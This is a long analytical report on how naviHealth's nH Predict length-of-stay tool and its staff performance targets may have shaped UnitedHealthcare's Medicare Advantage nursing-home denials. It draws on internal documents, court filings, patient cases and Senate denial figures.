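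Druga swore in February 2026 that naviHealth "does not use" nH Predict to deny care. That statement is in the present tense, but the patients are contesting denials of care from 2022 to March 2024. Optum said the same in November 2023, within that period, but not under oath. naviHealth had also changed its prior authorization workflow in May 2023, so a description of current practice may not apply to the earlier years.

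The US District Court for the District of Minnesota relied on Druga's statement about which facilities naviHealth uses nH Predict for, but left for later in the case the question of whether the tool makes coverage determinations.

Individual case files would be better evidence than either declaration. UnitedHealth Group offered to produce records for a random sample of the members the patients want to represent, and its lawyers say the other side never responded. The sample could show whether coverage tended to end near the predicted date and what the physician wrote each time. It would be less useful for showing why a coordinator chose one review date over another, and personnel files may not help much with that either. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth Group, swore that they generally leave out informal reprimands and managers' reasons for a dismissal. The best evidence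 on whether coordinators felt free to overrule the prediction will therefore probably come from internal messages and the coordinators themselves.

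## What staff and internal documents say about the 3% and 1% targets

Some internal messages and coordinators' accounts are already public because naviHealth employees gave them to Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints the reporters' four 2023 articles. According to documents described in the third article, naviHealth expected care coordinators (called "case managers" in the articles) to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

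### The reporting behind the four articles

Herman told Weissmann (2024), in the podcast episode *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, that the investigation began in November 2022, when a source who ran nursing homes complained to him about payment denials and mentioned an algorithm. After the first article appeared, former and current employees got in touch, and the reporters obtained memos, emails and training materials. Employees also demonstrated the tool on real patients, with the names hidden, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

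| Article (2023) | Main subject | Internal material | naviHealth staff interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 13 | Insurers' use of predictions when they end coverage | Confidential corporate documents, alongside court filings and federal records | None listed |
| July 11 | Staff complaints about denials in 2021 | Internal communications | Five former employees |
| November 14 | The 3% and 1% targets | Performance goals, a staff presentation, training documents and messages | Three former employees, plus a current coordinator who demonstrated the tool |
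| December 28 | Undisclosed rules on admission | Documents setting out the rules and the instruction to drop them | One current and one former employee |

The same person may appear in more than one article, so the series draws on between six and eleven naviHealth employees, at a company that had about 2,000 nurses and therapists in early 2026. People who contact a reporter after a critical article are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with their employer. Their accounts are good evidence that the events they describe happened, but weak evidence of how common those events were.

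The documents are stronger evidence, because naviHealth wrote them for its own staff before the patients sued. Ross and Herman quote only short passages from them, though, so some context is missing. Ars Technica and AHCJ, an association of health journalists, later repeated the two targets from STAT's reporting, so their articles don't independently confirm them.

### The complaints of 2021

In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states noticed that medical directors were ending coverage for patients whom coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Several complained in internal messages that STAT later reviewed. In two cases, the patient still needed days of intravenous antibiotics on the predicted discharge date. One employee called such cases "pretty clear cut-and-dried" under Medicare's rules. Another reported having to argue for one patient twice, without success.

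Some of the complaints were about one medical director who repeatedly overruled coordinators. A supervisor replied that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." The supervisor told staff to keep documenting cases as well as they could, and said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases.

That reply is among the strongest evidence in the series, because a supervisor had little reason to invent a fault in the company's own review, but it concerns only one physician. A senior clinical manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains medical directors to read every document in a case and apply Medicare's rules.

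The messages support part of the company's account, because they show physicians making the final decision, even against a coordinator's advice. But they also show that physicians do not always decide carefully. It is harder to say whether the prediction caused these denials. Ross and Herman conclude that the medical directors deferred to it. A physician could also have ended coverage because they thought the patient could get the antibiotics at home, which Medicare's "practical matter" condition allows. In one case, a former employee said, the family was not comfortable giving the drug. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, a nonprofit that helps people with coverage disputes, cautioned that without all the details, nobody could tell whether such denials broke Medicare law.

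Former employees said the change began when Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020. Optum enlarged the clinical staff and standardized their training. Managers then resisted when coordinators tried to extend a stay past the predicted date, and asked those who tried repeatedly whether they needed retraining. One former reviewer said the job had become "basically not using your clinical judgment." Another former coordinator described milder pressure, saying managers wanted staff to "be conscious of" the predicted date. That person supported the tool because most patients want to go home and face a lower risk of infection there.

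Ross and Herman also report that naviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted. Allysia Druga later swore that the prediction helps set review dates, but the two accounts differ on how much freedom coordinators had to choose another date.

### What the targets measured

A document lists one coordinator's performance goals for 2023, including to "ensure appropriate utilization" by keeping the variance from the predicted length of stay at "<1% overall." The same coordinator's goal for 2022 was less than 3%. naviHealth calculated the variance on the total across patients, so if the tool predicted 100 days for ten patients together, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days to meet the 2023 goal, or less than 103 to meet the 2022 goal.

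A 2023 presentation to a larger group of employees also included the 1% target. It showed the coordinators' monthly results against the target, along with the average number of patients they handled each day and the share they spoke to in person. The coordinators it covered met the target early in the year but went slightly over it in the summer.

A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the target existed. She said it drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. She also said naviHealth did not apply it to an individual patient's care or use it on its own to judge an employee. But she said supervisors would look more closely at why a coordinator had missed the target, which they could do only if naviHealth calculated the figure for individual coordinators, as the goals document suggests. The target probably applied to a coordinator's whole caseload and never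 to a single patient. The company may have derived the 1% from its overall results, or tracked it at that level too.

Ross and Herman attribute the tighter goals to the leadership of Patrick Conway, a former chief clinician of Medicare who ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth. Conway favored "lean management", a method from Toyota's car factories for finding waste in each step of a process. He argued publicly that people generally prefer to be at home and asked how to get them out of nursing homes "as soon as possible." In a 2022 paper, he and colleagues at Optum reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. UnitedHealth would not disclose its total savings, which STAT estimated at several hundred million dollars a year.

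### What 1% allows

The 1% target makes sense only as an average across patients, because nobody can time one person's recovery that closely. The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, a patient in Wisconsin, and 1% of that is about four hours.

Suppose a coordinator handles 100 stays, each predicted at 17 days. The predictions total 1,700 days, so the 1% target allows 17 extra days. One patient who stays 30 days longer than predicted puts the coordinator 13 days over that allowance, unless other patients leave early. The 3% target would have allowed 51 extra days, leaving 21 after that patient's stay.

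The coordinator who demonstrated the tool for STAT had 27 patients. At 17 days each, their predicted stays total 459 days. One percent of that is less than five days, which a single chest infection could add to one patient's stay.

Luck would also determine much of the result. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of eight days per patient. This figure is invented, since naviHealth has published no error rate. Over 100 independent stays, the errors would partly cancel out, but the total would typically miss by 8 × √100 = 80 days in either direction, almost five times the 17 days the 1% limit allows. A coordinator who did everything well would still exceed the 1% limit about 42% of the time and a 3% limit about 26% of the time.

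The same target is reasonable for a whole company. Over 100,000 stays, chance would typically move the total by about 2,500 days, while the 1% allowance would be 17,000 days. A company that missed the target would know that something had changed, such as the condition of its patients or the way it managed them. But if one coordinator missed it over a couple of months, that would be very weak evidence about the quality of her work. So it matters whether naviHealth used the target to watch its overall results or to judge individuals.

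The move from 3% to 1% may also have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 document stated that the calculation included "short stays", where a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. Suppose that five of the 100 patients leave after only three days, a combined 70 days earlier than predicted. The other 95 can then stay a combined 87 days longer than predicted before the coordinator exceeds 1%. If naviHealth left short stays out in 2022, the same 95 patients would have had an allowance of only 48 days at 3%, so the new target would have been easier to meet. It's unclear whether naviHealth did leave them out, and Lynch and other former coordinators experienced the change as a tightening.

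However, because the coordinator's figure includes short stays, a patient who gets worse and goes back to the hospital on the third day improves it.

The presentation shows that meeting the target was possible, at least for a time. In naviHealth's 2019 white paper, stays at one large plan already averaged 3% below the expected number of days, so naviHealth was comparing stays with a target before Optum bought it. The use of that comparison to manage individual employees seems to have changed, but the only evidence of this for the period before 2020 is employees' recollections.

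### Amber Lynch's dismissal

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, is the only naviHealth employee in the series who gave her name. As a care coordinator, she visited nursing homes, tracked patients' stays and told families about coming denials. Some relatives screamed at her, and patients told her, "You're going to cut me." She explained that a physician made the final decision.

Lynch told Ross and Herman that her managers held her personally to the length-of-stay target, first at less than 3% and then at less than 1%. She considered the lower figure "insane" because it did not allow for pneumonia, Covid or another illness flaring up during the stay.

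Lynch described a 78-year-old man who, after knee surgery, still could not climb the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date came. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump", or go up and down the stairs while seated. The home's director of rehabilitation answered that he was 78 and wasn't going to do that. Lynch said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the episode shows how hard managers pushed for the predicted date but isn't a clear example of a wrongful denial.

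naviHealth put Lynch on a performance plan, gave her opportunities to meet its goals, and fired her in the spring of 2023. She said it did so because she had missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and because she had missed deadlines for filing documentation. She blamed the late paperwork on the number of patients she had each day. Ars Technica also gives both reasons.

Her dismissal had two stated reasons, so nobody outside the company can tell whether naviHealth would have fired her over the target alone. Late documentation is an ordinary ground for dismissal, and it matters in this job because a medical director or an outside reviewer needs current records. But if her account is right, the target was part of the case against her, which fits poorly with the idea that naviHealth used the figure only to understand its overall results. Ross and Herman report no company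 comment on her dismissal, though UnitedHealth told them it considers "a wide variety of factors" when it assesses clinicians.

No other employee in the series reports losing a job over the target. The other former coordinators said they risked discipline and possibly dismissal if they missed it, and one said that staff had to make the predicted date happen "or there's consequences." Michelle Freed, a patient's daughter, gave a second-hand account of the same fear, recalling that a coordinator told her, "You have to stay in your lane or else."

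These accounts support the claim that coordinators risked dismissal, or at least believed they did, but they don't show that naviHealth regularly dismissed people for missing the target. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since the coordinators covered by the presentation were over 1% by the summer and none of the reporters' sources describes a wave of firings afterwards.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), allege that the company disciplines or terminates employees who deviate from the tool's recommendations. They give no examples in their argument, but they asked the court for disciplinary records that could supply some. UnitedHealth Group objected that these records are in at least three database systems, with no way to search them all by keyword, so someone would have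 to open each personnel file. If so, the company probably had no ready count of how many coordinators it had disciplined over the target. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has since ordered it to produce the coordinators' records.

### How a target can affect denials

A coordinator cannot end coverage, but the target gives her a reason to want it to end by the predicted date. Suppose a patient with a 17-day prediction is still unsteady on day 15. If the coordinator approves another week, the stay reaches 22 days and uses five of the 17 extra days the target allows across her 100 stays. If she refers the case and a medical director ends coverage, the stay finishes near day 17 and uses few or none of them.

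If medical directors deny half of the close cases they see, and the target leads coordinators to refer 20 such cases instead of 10, denials would rise from five to ten. This would happen even if the physicians reviewed cases exactly as before and never looked at a prediction. Some of the additional denials could be correct. The company's statement that only physicians deny coverage would still be true, but it would leave out the target's effect on the number of denials.

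Coordinators can also help meet the target harmlessly, by ordering a wheelchair ramp in the first week instead of the third or arranging home therapy before the family asks. The patient then goes home sooner without losing any care she needs. A premature denial also reduces the total number of days, so managers can't tell from the total which happened. That is a weakness of the measure even if every manager uses it with good intentions.

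The former coordinators described having less freedom to extend stays than the company says they have. Lynch and the others told Ross and Herman that most of their requests for extensions failed. Druga swore that coordinators can authorize more days themselves. If so, it isn't clear why they needed to ask. Managers may have expected them to ask once the predicted date had passed, or the requests may have concerned only doubtful cases. naviHealth's records of who approved each extension would settle this.

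In its training documents, naviHealth prepared coordinators for these disagreements. In one, it told them to discuss the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. This may simply have been considerate planning. Another, which naviHealth updated soon after the 2020 purchase, covered how to respond to nurses who thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. Coordinators were to answer, in part, that the prediction came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients. The document followed this with the question, "Why would this patient be any different?"

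A naviHealth spokesperson said the scripted question was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. That is possible, because a nurse can answer it with facts about the patient. But the question makes the predicted stay the default, so the nurse has to prove an exception, while Medicare's test depends only on what care the patient needs. The question is also the clearest documentary sign that staff used the prediction to argue about whether a patient should stay, not only to plan the return home. The document alone doesn't show how often coordinators followed the script.

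Appeals added to the pressure because they typically lengthened a stay by several days. A supervisor showed coordinators figures indicating that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023. Lynch said her own supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. Another former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. By her informal estimate, a new denial followed "99.9% of the time". naviHealth replied that it asks about appeals to improve its services, and that it may issue another denial if an obstacle to discharge is gone or if it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

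More generally, UnitedHealth said that claims that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care are false." It said that medical directors make the denials under Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric." In court, UnitedHealth Group argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only physicians deny coverage, and it offered the medical directors' performance criteria instead. It also cited an earlier case in the same court, in which a judge found it "too remote and speculative" to suppose that poor reviews drove employees to improper conduct.

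Riebel and colleagues answered that coordinators recommend the notices that end coverage, and that naviHealth directly evaluates coordinators on how closely they follow the tool. The company's argument also leaves out referrals, which happen before a physician opens the file.

### The undisclosed rules on admission

The December article concerned patients who had not yet reached a nursing facility. Internal documents listed types of request that naviHealth's prior authorization reviewers had to send straight to a medical director, whatever they thought of the case themselves. The list included:

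- most patients who already lived permanently in a nursing home
- patients whose dementia or other cognitive impairment affected their "participation or benefit from daily skilled therapy"
- patients with wounds, even wounds that exposed bone
- patients moving from a long-term acute care hospital to a skilled nursing facility

naviHealth later added exceptions for some nursing-home residents, such as those with a new feeding tube or on intravenous antibiotics. Neither patients nor their doctors knew about the rules.

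Under these rules, a reviewer could approve a rehabilitation request for a woman with a broken hip if she lived in an apartment, but could neither approve nor deny the same request if she lived in a nursing home. The usual description of reviewers, that they may approve requests but not deny them, was therefore incomplete for nursing-home residents at the time.

The effect of the rules depends on how often medical directors denied the requests referred to them. A current employee said they did so "all the time", and a former employee who had been directly involved in the review process agreed, though neither knew the actual rate. naviHealth rejected their description but said that it did not know its denial rates either. It said these cases were more complex and needed a physician's expertise. That is plausible for a patient with dementia and several illnesses, but it is a less convincing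 reason to stop a nurse from approving care for a straightforward hip fracture because of where the patient lives.

On November 8, 2023, managers told reviewers they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" and could use more discretion. naviHealth said an internal review had found that its nurses and therapists could handle more of the cases, and denied that government scrutiny had prompted the change. The current employee said managers then asked reviewers to log approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The company's spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction.

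These rules sorted patients by fixed categories, not by predicted length of stay, so they are not direct evidence about nH Predict. But the two employees also told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the tool to screen requests for skilled nursing care, and the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023. naviHealth declined to confirm this, saying only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Druga did not say in her later declaration that the tool screened anyone out, but she confirmed that it was part of the prior authorization workflow until May 2023, roughly when the employee said the screening stopped. The anonymous employees were therefore largely right on this point.

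## What the files of individual patients show

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict had estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her plan stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman obtained her case records, which are the most direct public evidence linking a prediction to a denial.

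naviHealth's reviewers mentioned the prediction repeatedly when they assessed whether Walter still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days again while asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. Yet medical notes from that month describe pain at the top of the scale, and Walter could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. The plan concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone.

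Walter contested the denial for more than a year. She presumably lost the early appeals, because her case reached a federal judge, probably an administrative law judge, who hears appeals at a later stage. The judge called the plan's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the plan owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. In the meantime she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid. She died in December 2022.

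Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealthcare. In June 2019 naviHealth had not yet started reviewing stays for UnitedHealthcare, and UnitedHealth bought the company eleven months later. The case is therefore not evidence that UnitedHealthcare broke a promise to its own members. It also complicates the former employees' account that naviHealth became rigid about the prediction only after the purchase, because a physician was citing the prediction before then.

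In 2026 Allysia Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care, and the company's lawyers wrote that medical directors do not rely on it. Walter's 2019 record doesn't disprove these statements, because both are in the present tense. It does show that at least one medical director knew a patient's predicted stay when reviewing her coverage, which the sworn declarations leave open. The company could argue, perhaps correctly, that the physician mentioned the number as background and based the decision on Walter's recovery, but a physician applying only Medicare's criteria has little reason to mention how long similar patients stayed.

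### Other patients whose predictions are public

The clearest case involving a UnitedHealthcare member is Dolores Millam's. She broke her leg in 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, after surgery, with orders from her doctor to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, until about August 18. A few days after that, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift, her family received notice that payment had ended.

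Millam lost two appeals. The outside reviewer found no medical issues that required daily skilled nursing. She stayed until late October, which cost almost $40,000, and in November a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full. Ross and Herman do not report that any physician cited the prediction in her case, so only the dates connect it to the denial. The gap between the predicted 15 days and the doctor's six weeks suggests that the software gave little weight to the doctor's order or did not have it.

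LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, described another case to a Senate subcommittee. The tool predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days, and the plan did not cover those days. LeadingAge's members earn money from longer stays, and its account doesn't establish whether the patient could have received the medicine at home.

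Gary Bent's case partly supports the company. Bent, a retired physics professor with UnitedHealthcare coverage, needed rehabilitation after brain surgery in 2022, and his doctors expected it to take eight weeks. His widow, Gloria Bent, said naviHealth called her with a discharge date of July 4 before the nursing facility had evaluated him. naviHealth says its policy is to run nH Predict after that evaluation. But naviHealth then dropped the July 4 date and did not issue its first denial until July 23. Nobody told Gloria Bent that the date came from nH Predict, but if it did, the company let her husband stay at least 19 days longer than predicted.

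### Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff

The Minnesota lawsuit began with the cases of two Wisconsin men who were in skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth uses the tool. The accounts of their cases in the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) are allegations, and the complaint does not give a predicted stay for either man.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. His health was failing, and he entered a nursing home as a hospice patient. After about a month he began to improve, and on June 24 his orthopedic doctor cleared him for physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare covered his care from July 1 to July 20, then ended payment, saying more days were "not medically necessary." His physical therapists thought he still needed intensive therapy and recorded weakness and reduced movement in their notes.

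Lokken's family appealed. The company replied that he had no acute medical problems, could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. If the lawyers describe the letter accurately, the company did not address whether he needed skilled therapy every day, which can qualify a patient for coverage even without an acute problem. The lawyers also allege that the company never reviewed the therapists' notes, but they do not explain how they know this.

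The family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died in the nursing home in July 2023, or roughly $144,000 to $168,000 for the year. The denial could account for only part of that cost, because Medicare covers at most 100 days, and he had about 80 left if his covered days began on July 1. At the rate his family paid, those 80 days would have cost $32,000 to $37,000.

Dale Tetzloff, who was 74, had a stroke in October 2022. His doctor thought he needed at least 100 days in a nursing facility. UnitedHealthcare ended coverage after 20. After a second appeal, one of the company's doctors reviewed his records and agreed that he needed more time, but the company ended coverage again at 40 days. Tetzloff's doctor objected without success, and when Tetzloff asked for the reason, the company allegedly told him it was confidential. He paid more than $70,000 over about ten months and died in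 October 2023.

According to the complaint, a company doctor "finally" reviewed Tetzloff's records after the second appeal, which implies that none had done so before. If true, this contradicts the company's central claim that a physician makes every denial. But a family cannot see who opened a file inside naviHealth, so supporting the allegation would require the company's review records. The reversal also shows that a company physician could extend a stay. Tetzloff's estate is no longer among the plaintiffs.

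### The plaintiffs added in 2024

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) covers Lokken and seven other patients. Five of the seven allege that UnitedHealthcare ended payment while they were in a nursing facility or a rehabilitation hospital. No predicted length of stay is public for any of them. The table gives the number of days from admission to the first notice that payment would end.

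| Patient | Facility and admission | Days to first notice | Care doctors recommended | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glennette Kell | SNF, August 2023 | 15 | About three months | Won one, then lost |
| Carol Clemens | SNF, December 2023 | 10 | About one month | Lost |
| Carol Clemens | SNF, January 2024 | 18 | About five weeks | Lost |
| Frank Perry | Rehabilitation hospital, April 2023 | About 14 | Three to four weeks | None described |
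| Frank Perry | SNF, May 2023 | About 10 | Not given separately | Lost |
| Frank Perry | Rehabilitation hospital, autumn 2023 | About 10 | At least three weeks | Lost |
| Frank Perry | SNF, December 2023 | 12 | Four to six weeks | Lost |
| Frank Perry | SNF, January 2024 | About 14 | At least three weeks | Won two |
| Jackie Martin | SNF, April 2023 | 11 | Not given | Won two |
| Carolyn Williams | SNF, March 2023 | "Within days" | 10 to 14 days expected | Won one |
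| Carolyn Williams | SNF, May 2023 | About 12 | Not given | Apparently lost |

Nine of the stays are relevant to nH Predict. Perry's two stays in rehabilitation hospitals provide little evidence about it, because Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the tool in those facilities.

Darlene Buckner and William Hull are missing from the table because neither received such a notice in a nursing facility. Riebel and colleagues list Buckner's care as denied after about 8 days, but she spent those days in an acute-care hospital. Before that, in November 2023, UnitedHealthcare had refused to authorize rehabilitation after her triple bypass surgery, and she won an appeal the next day. Hull asked for a place in a nursing facility after a heart attack, and UnitedHealthcare refused on July 24, 2023. He went home and had a major stroke four days later.

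According to Druga, naviHealth removed the tool from prior authorization in May 2023, before both refusals. A naviHealth employee told STAT that the change came in the summer, so the tool may still have been in use when Hull was refused, but not when Buckner was.

Tetzloff's notice came after 20 days, and Lokken's came 19 days after UnitedHealthcare began covering his care, though he had been in the nursing home since May. Apart from Williams's first stay, the other notices in nursing facilities came 10 to 18 days after admission. Riebel and colleagues call the patients' stories "remarkably similar" and attribute the similarity to nH Predict. Predictions of about two weeks would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who know that most patients leave after about two weeks. At the northeastern plan in naviHealth's white paper, the average stay had fallen to 14.1 days by 2019. The missing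 predictions would help show which explanation is right. If Kell's prediction was 15 days and Clemens's was 40, the similar timing of their notices would be evidence against the lawyers' theory.

In several of these cases the patient plainly could not manage at home, but that alone did not determine whether Medicare covered the stay. A metal frame held Kell's leg rigid, and she needed another operation before she could walk. In late September the outside reviewer found that ending her skilled nursing was "not appropriate". Two weeks later the reviewer found that she no longer needed it, although she still could not walk. She needed a lot of help, but may not have needed a nurse or therapist every day. Kell paid about $10,000 to stay.

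Clemens has a stronger case on this point, if the allegations are right. She could not eat solid food, was at risk of inhaling what she swallowed, and had not finished speech therapy, which is a skilled service. The outside reviewer still rejected her appeal. She went home on January 3, 2024, fell on January 6, and was in the emergency room with bleeding around the brain on January 9.

Lokken and the five patients in the table won six first-level appeals over nursing-facility stays and lost six or seven, depending on how one reads the account of Williams's second stay. The losses are some evidence for the company, because they suggest that an outside reviewer with no stake in naviHealth's targets often agreed with its decisions. But a judge later disagreed with the reviewer's decision against Millam.

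UnitedHealth has not accepted these accounts. In a proposed answer filed with *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), it admitted that the patients belonged to its affiliates' plans and received care after hospital stays, but denied that nH Predict determined their coverage. As of August 2026, neither side had questioned a fact witness under oath. Clemens, Perry and Hull are now represented in the lawsuit by their estates.

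### New notices after a successful appeal

Four of the plaintiffs describe winning an appeal and then receiving another termination notice. Jackie Martin, who had fractured his back, received his first notice on May 2, 2023, and won his appeal. naviHealth employees then told his son on a conference call that the weekly notices would continue. The second came on May 10, and Martin won again. The third came on May 16, and he gave up and went home, where he died four days later. The two successful appeals had extended his coverage by 14 days, from May 4 to May 18.

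Kell's second denial letter arrived the day before the outside reviewer upheld her first appeal. Perry won his appeal on March 4, 2024, and received another denial on March 5. His wife said that a UnitedHealth representative then told her the denial was a mistake and he would be covered until at least March 24, but naviHealth insisted that coverage had ended. Williams won her first appeal on what the complaint calls a technicality and received a new denial shortly afterwards.

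Families outside the lawsuit describe the same cycle of denials and appeals. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's care and lost a third a few days after the second. He went home with a fever, and the next morning he did not recognize her. He had bacterial meningitis. Michelle Freed said she came to expect denials of her mother's care on Thursdays, each followed by a successful appeal and a new denial the next week.

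These accounts fit what a former coordinator told STAT about restarting the review as soon as a patient won. They are good evidence that naviHealth issued new denials after patients won appeals, especially because Bent also gave her account under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Perry's condition probably did not change much between March 4 and March 5, so his new notice probably reflected naviHealth's disagreement with the outside reviewer, which the company gives as one reason for repeat denials.

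The cycle is weaker evidence about nH Predict. A company determined to enforce a predicted date would keep issuing notices after it passed, but so would a medical director who believed the patient no longer qualified.

### The limits of case evidence

Patient files are most useful for establishing the order of events and the reasons people wrote down before anyone expected a lawsuit. A single file can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Walter's file, for example, is enough to show that a naviHealth physician cited a prediction in a coverage decision.

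They are much less useful for showing how often it happened. If an insurer ended payment for 20,000 nursing-home stays without looking at any predictions, and 5% of the end dates matched the predicted date by chance, 1,000 patients would have dates that matched as closely as Walter's. STAT's articles and the two complaints describe around twenty patients, while naviHealth worked for plans with more than 15 million members.

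The known predictions come disproportionately from disputed cases. A patient who went home on the predicted date and recovered well has little reason to call a reporter or a lawyer. Walter, Millam, Lokken, Tetzloff and Buckner all lived in Wisconsin, where older people can get free legal help with Medicare denials, which may explain why so many of the known cases come from one state. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who provides that help, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint.

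Huberty also said that the Medicare Advantage patients she represents rarely stay more than 14 days before denials begin. The complaints cite her interview but apply the claim to patients in general. People seek her help because a plan has denied them care, so their cases don't show how long a typical member stays. These cases can also miss harm, because someone who accepts a wrongful denial and goes home may never appear in any public record.

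A file also cannot show what would have happened without the tool. The medical director in Walter's case might have ended her coverage on the same day after reading only the therapy notes, and insurers denied nursing-home care long before they had software to predict its length. It is similarly hard to know whether the denials caused the patients' injuries. The lawyers allege that repeated denials led to Martin's death and that staff in a nursing facility would probably have recognized Hull's stroke symptoms. The claim about Hull is plausible, because nurses know the signs of a stroke, but the account of Martin's case includes no cause of death and no doctor's opinion that a longer stay would have saved him.

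## Denial and appeal figures from federal investigators

Two federal investigations obtained counts of denials from the insurers themselves, which case files can't provide. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, covers the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers from 2019 to 2022. Court papers in the Minnesota case misdate the report to 2022. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examines requests from June 2024.

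Both investigations counted prior authorization decisions but not decisions to stop paying for a stay that has already begun, which are at the center of the lawsuit.

### UnitedHealthcare's denials, 2019 to 2022

The patients' lawyers cite a rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Both figures are in the Senate report and match the counts by type of facility in its appendix. The table gives the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied, with the number of requests in parentheses.

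| Year | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term acute care hospital | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% (215,469) | 43.6% (34,476) | 53.7% (7,802) | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% (198,453) | 41.8% (34,546) | 50.9% (7,194) | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% (252,873) | 55.4% (45,682) | 69.2% (9,189) | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% (272,687) | 71.4% (46,395) | 83.7% (8,393) | 22.7% |

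UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, an increase of 161%, though the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives the increase as 172%. Over the same years, the company's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators collected only that combined rate, so they could not have seen the change in post-acute care.

Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. Some of that growth came from a 27% rise in requests. At the 2019 rates, UnitedHealthcare would have denied about 28,600 requests in 2022, so the higher rates account for roughly 46,000 of that year's denials.

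Skilled nursing facilities accounted for about 60% of the growth in denials, and rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals accounted for the other 40%. Allysia Druga said in a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in the latter two settings. If she is right, something else increased denials there, and it could have increased nursing-facility denials too.

Cost is one possible reason. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average SNF stay and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private plans negotiate their own prices, but they probably still save thousands of dollars by sending a patient home instead of to a SNF.

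### What else changed in those years

The subcommittee's staff link the rise in SNF denials to naviHealth's arrival. They cite a March 2021 meeting agenda that described UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage division as "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth, and they treat 2022 as the first full year of the new arrangement. Druga, however, swore that naviHealth started this work around July 1, 2019. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, had an nH Predict estimate in August 2020, so naviHealth was handling at least some of the company's patients before the 2021 move. It may have taken over in stages, by region or by plan, though neither Druga nor the subcommittee describes this.

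The date matters because the SNF denial rate had already risen from 1.4% to 4.1% by 2020. NaviHealth could have contributed to that rise on Druga's timeline, but not if it took over only in 2021. Denial rates for each contractor would settle the question, but the appendix breaks the figures down only by insurer and facility type.

The pandemic also makes these years hard to compare. From March 2020 to May 2023, federal waivers relaxed some admission rules so hospitals could free up beds. Humana suspended prior authorization in parts of the country, and its denial rates fell in all three settings in 2020. But the waivers were still in force in 2022, and looser rules should have made denials less common, so they don't explain UnitedHealthcare's increase. The subcommittee's staff also found no sign that members had become less likely to need post-acute care.

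UnitedHealthcare was introducing software other than nH Predict at the same time. In April 2021 an internal committee approved a program that points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's records, which saved six to ten minutes per request in tests. A month later the committee tentatively approved an "auto authorization model", which sorts requests into those the company can approve automatically and those a person must review. In initial tests, this model sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the committee's minutes, the additional denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that clinicians still made the denials. Either program could have affected the rates.

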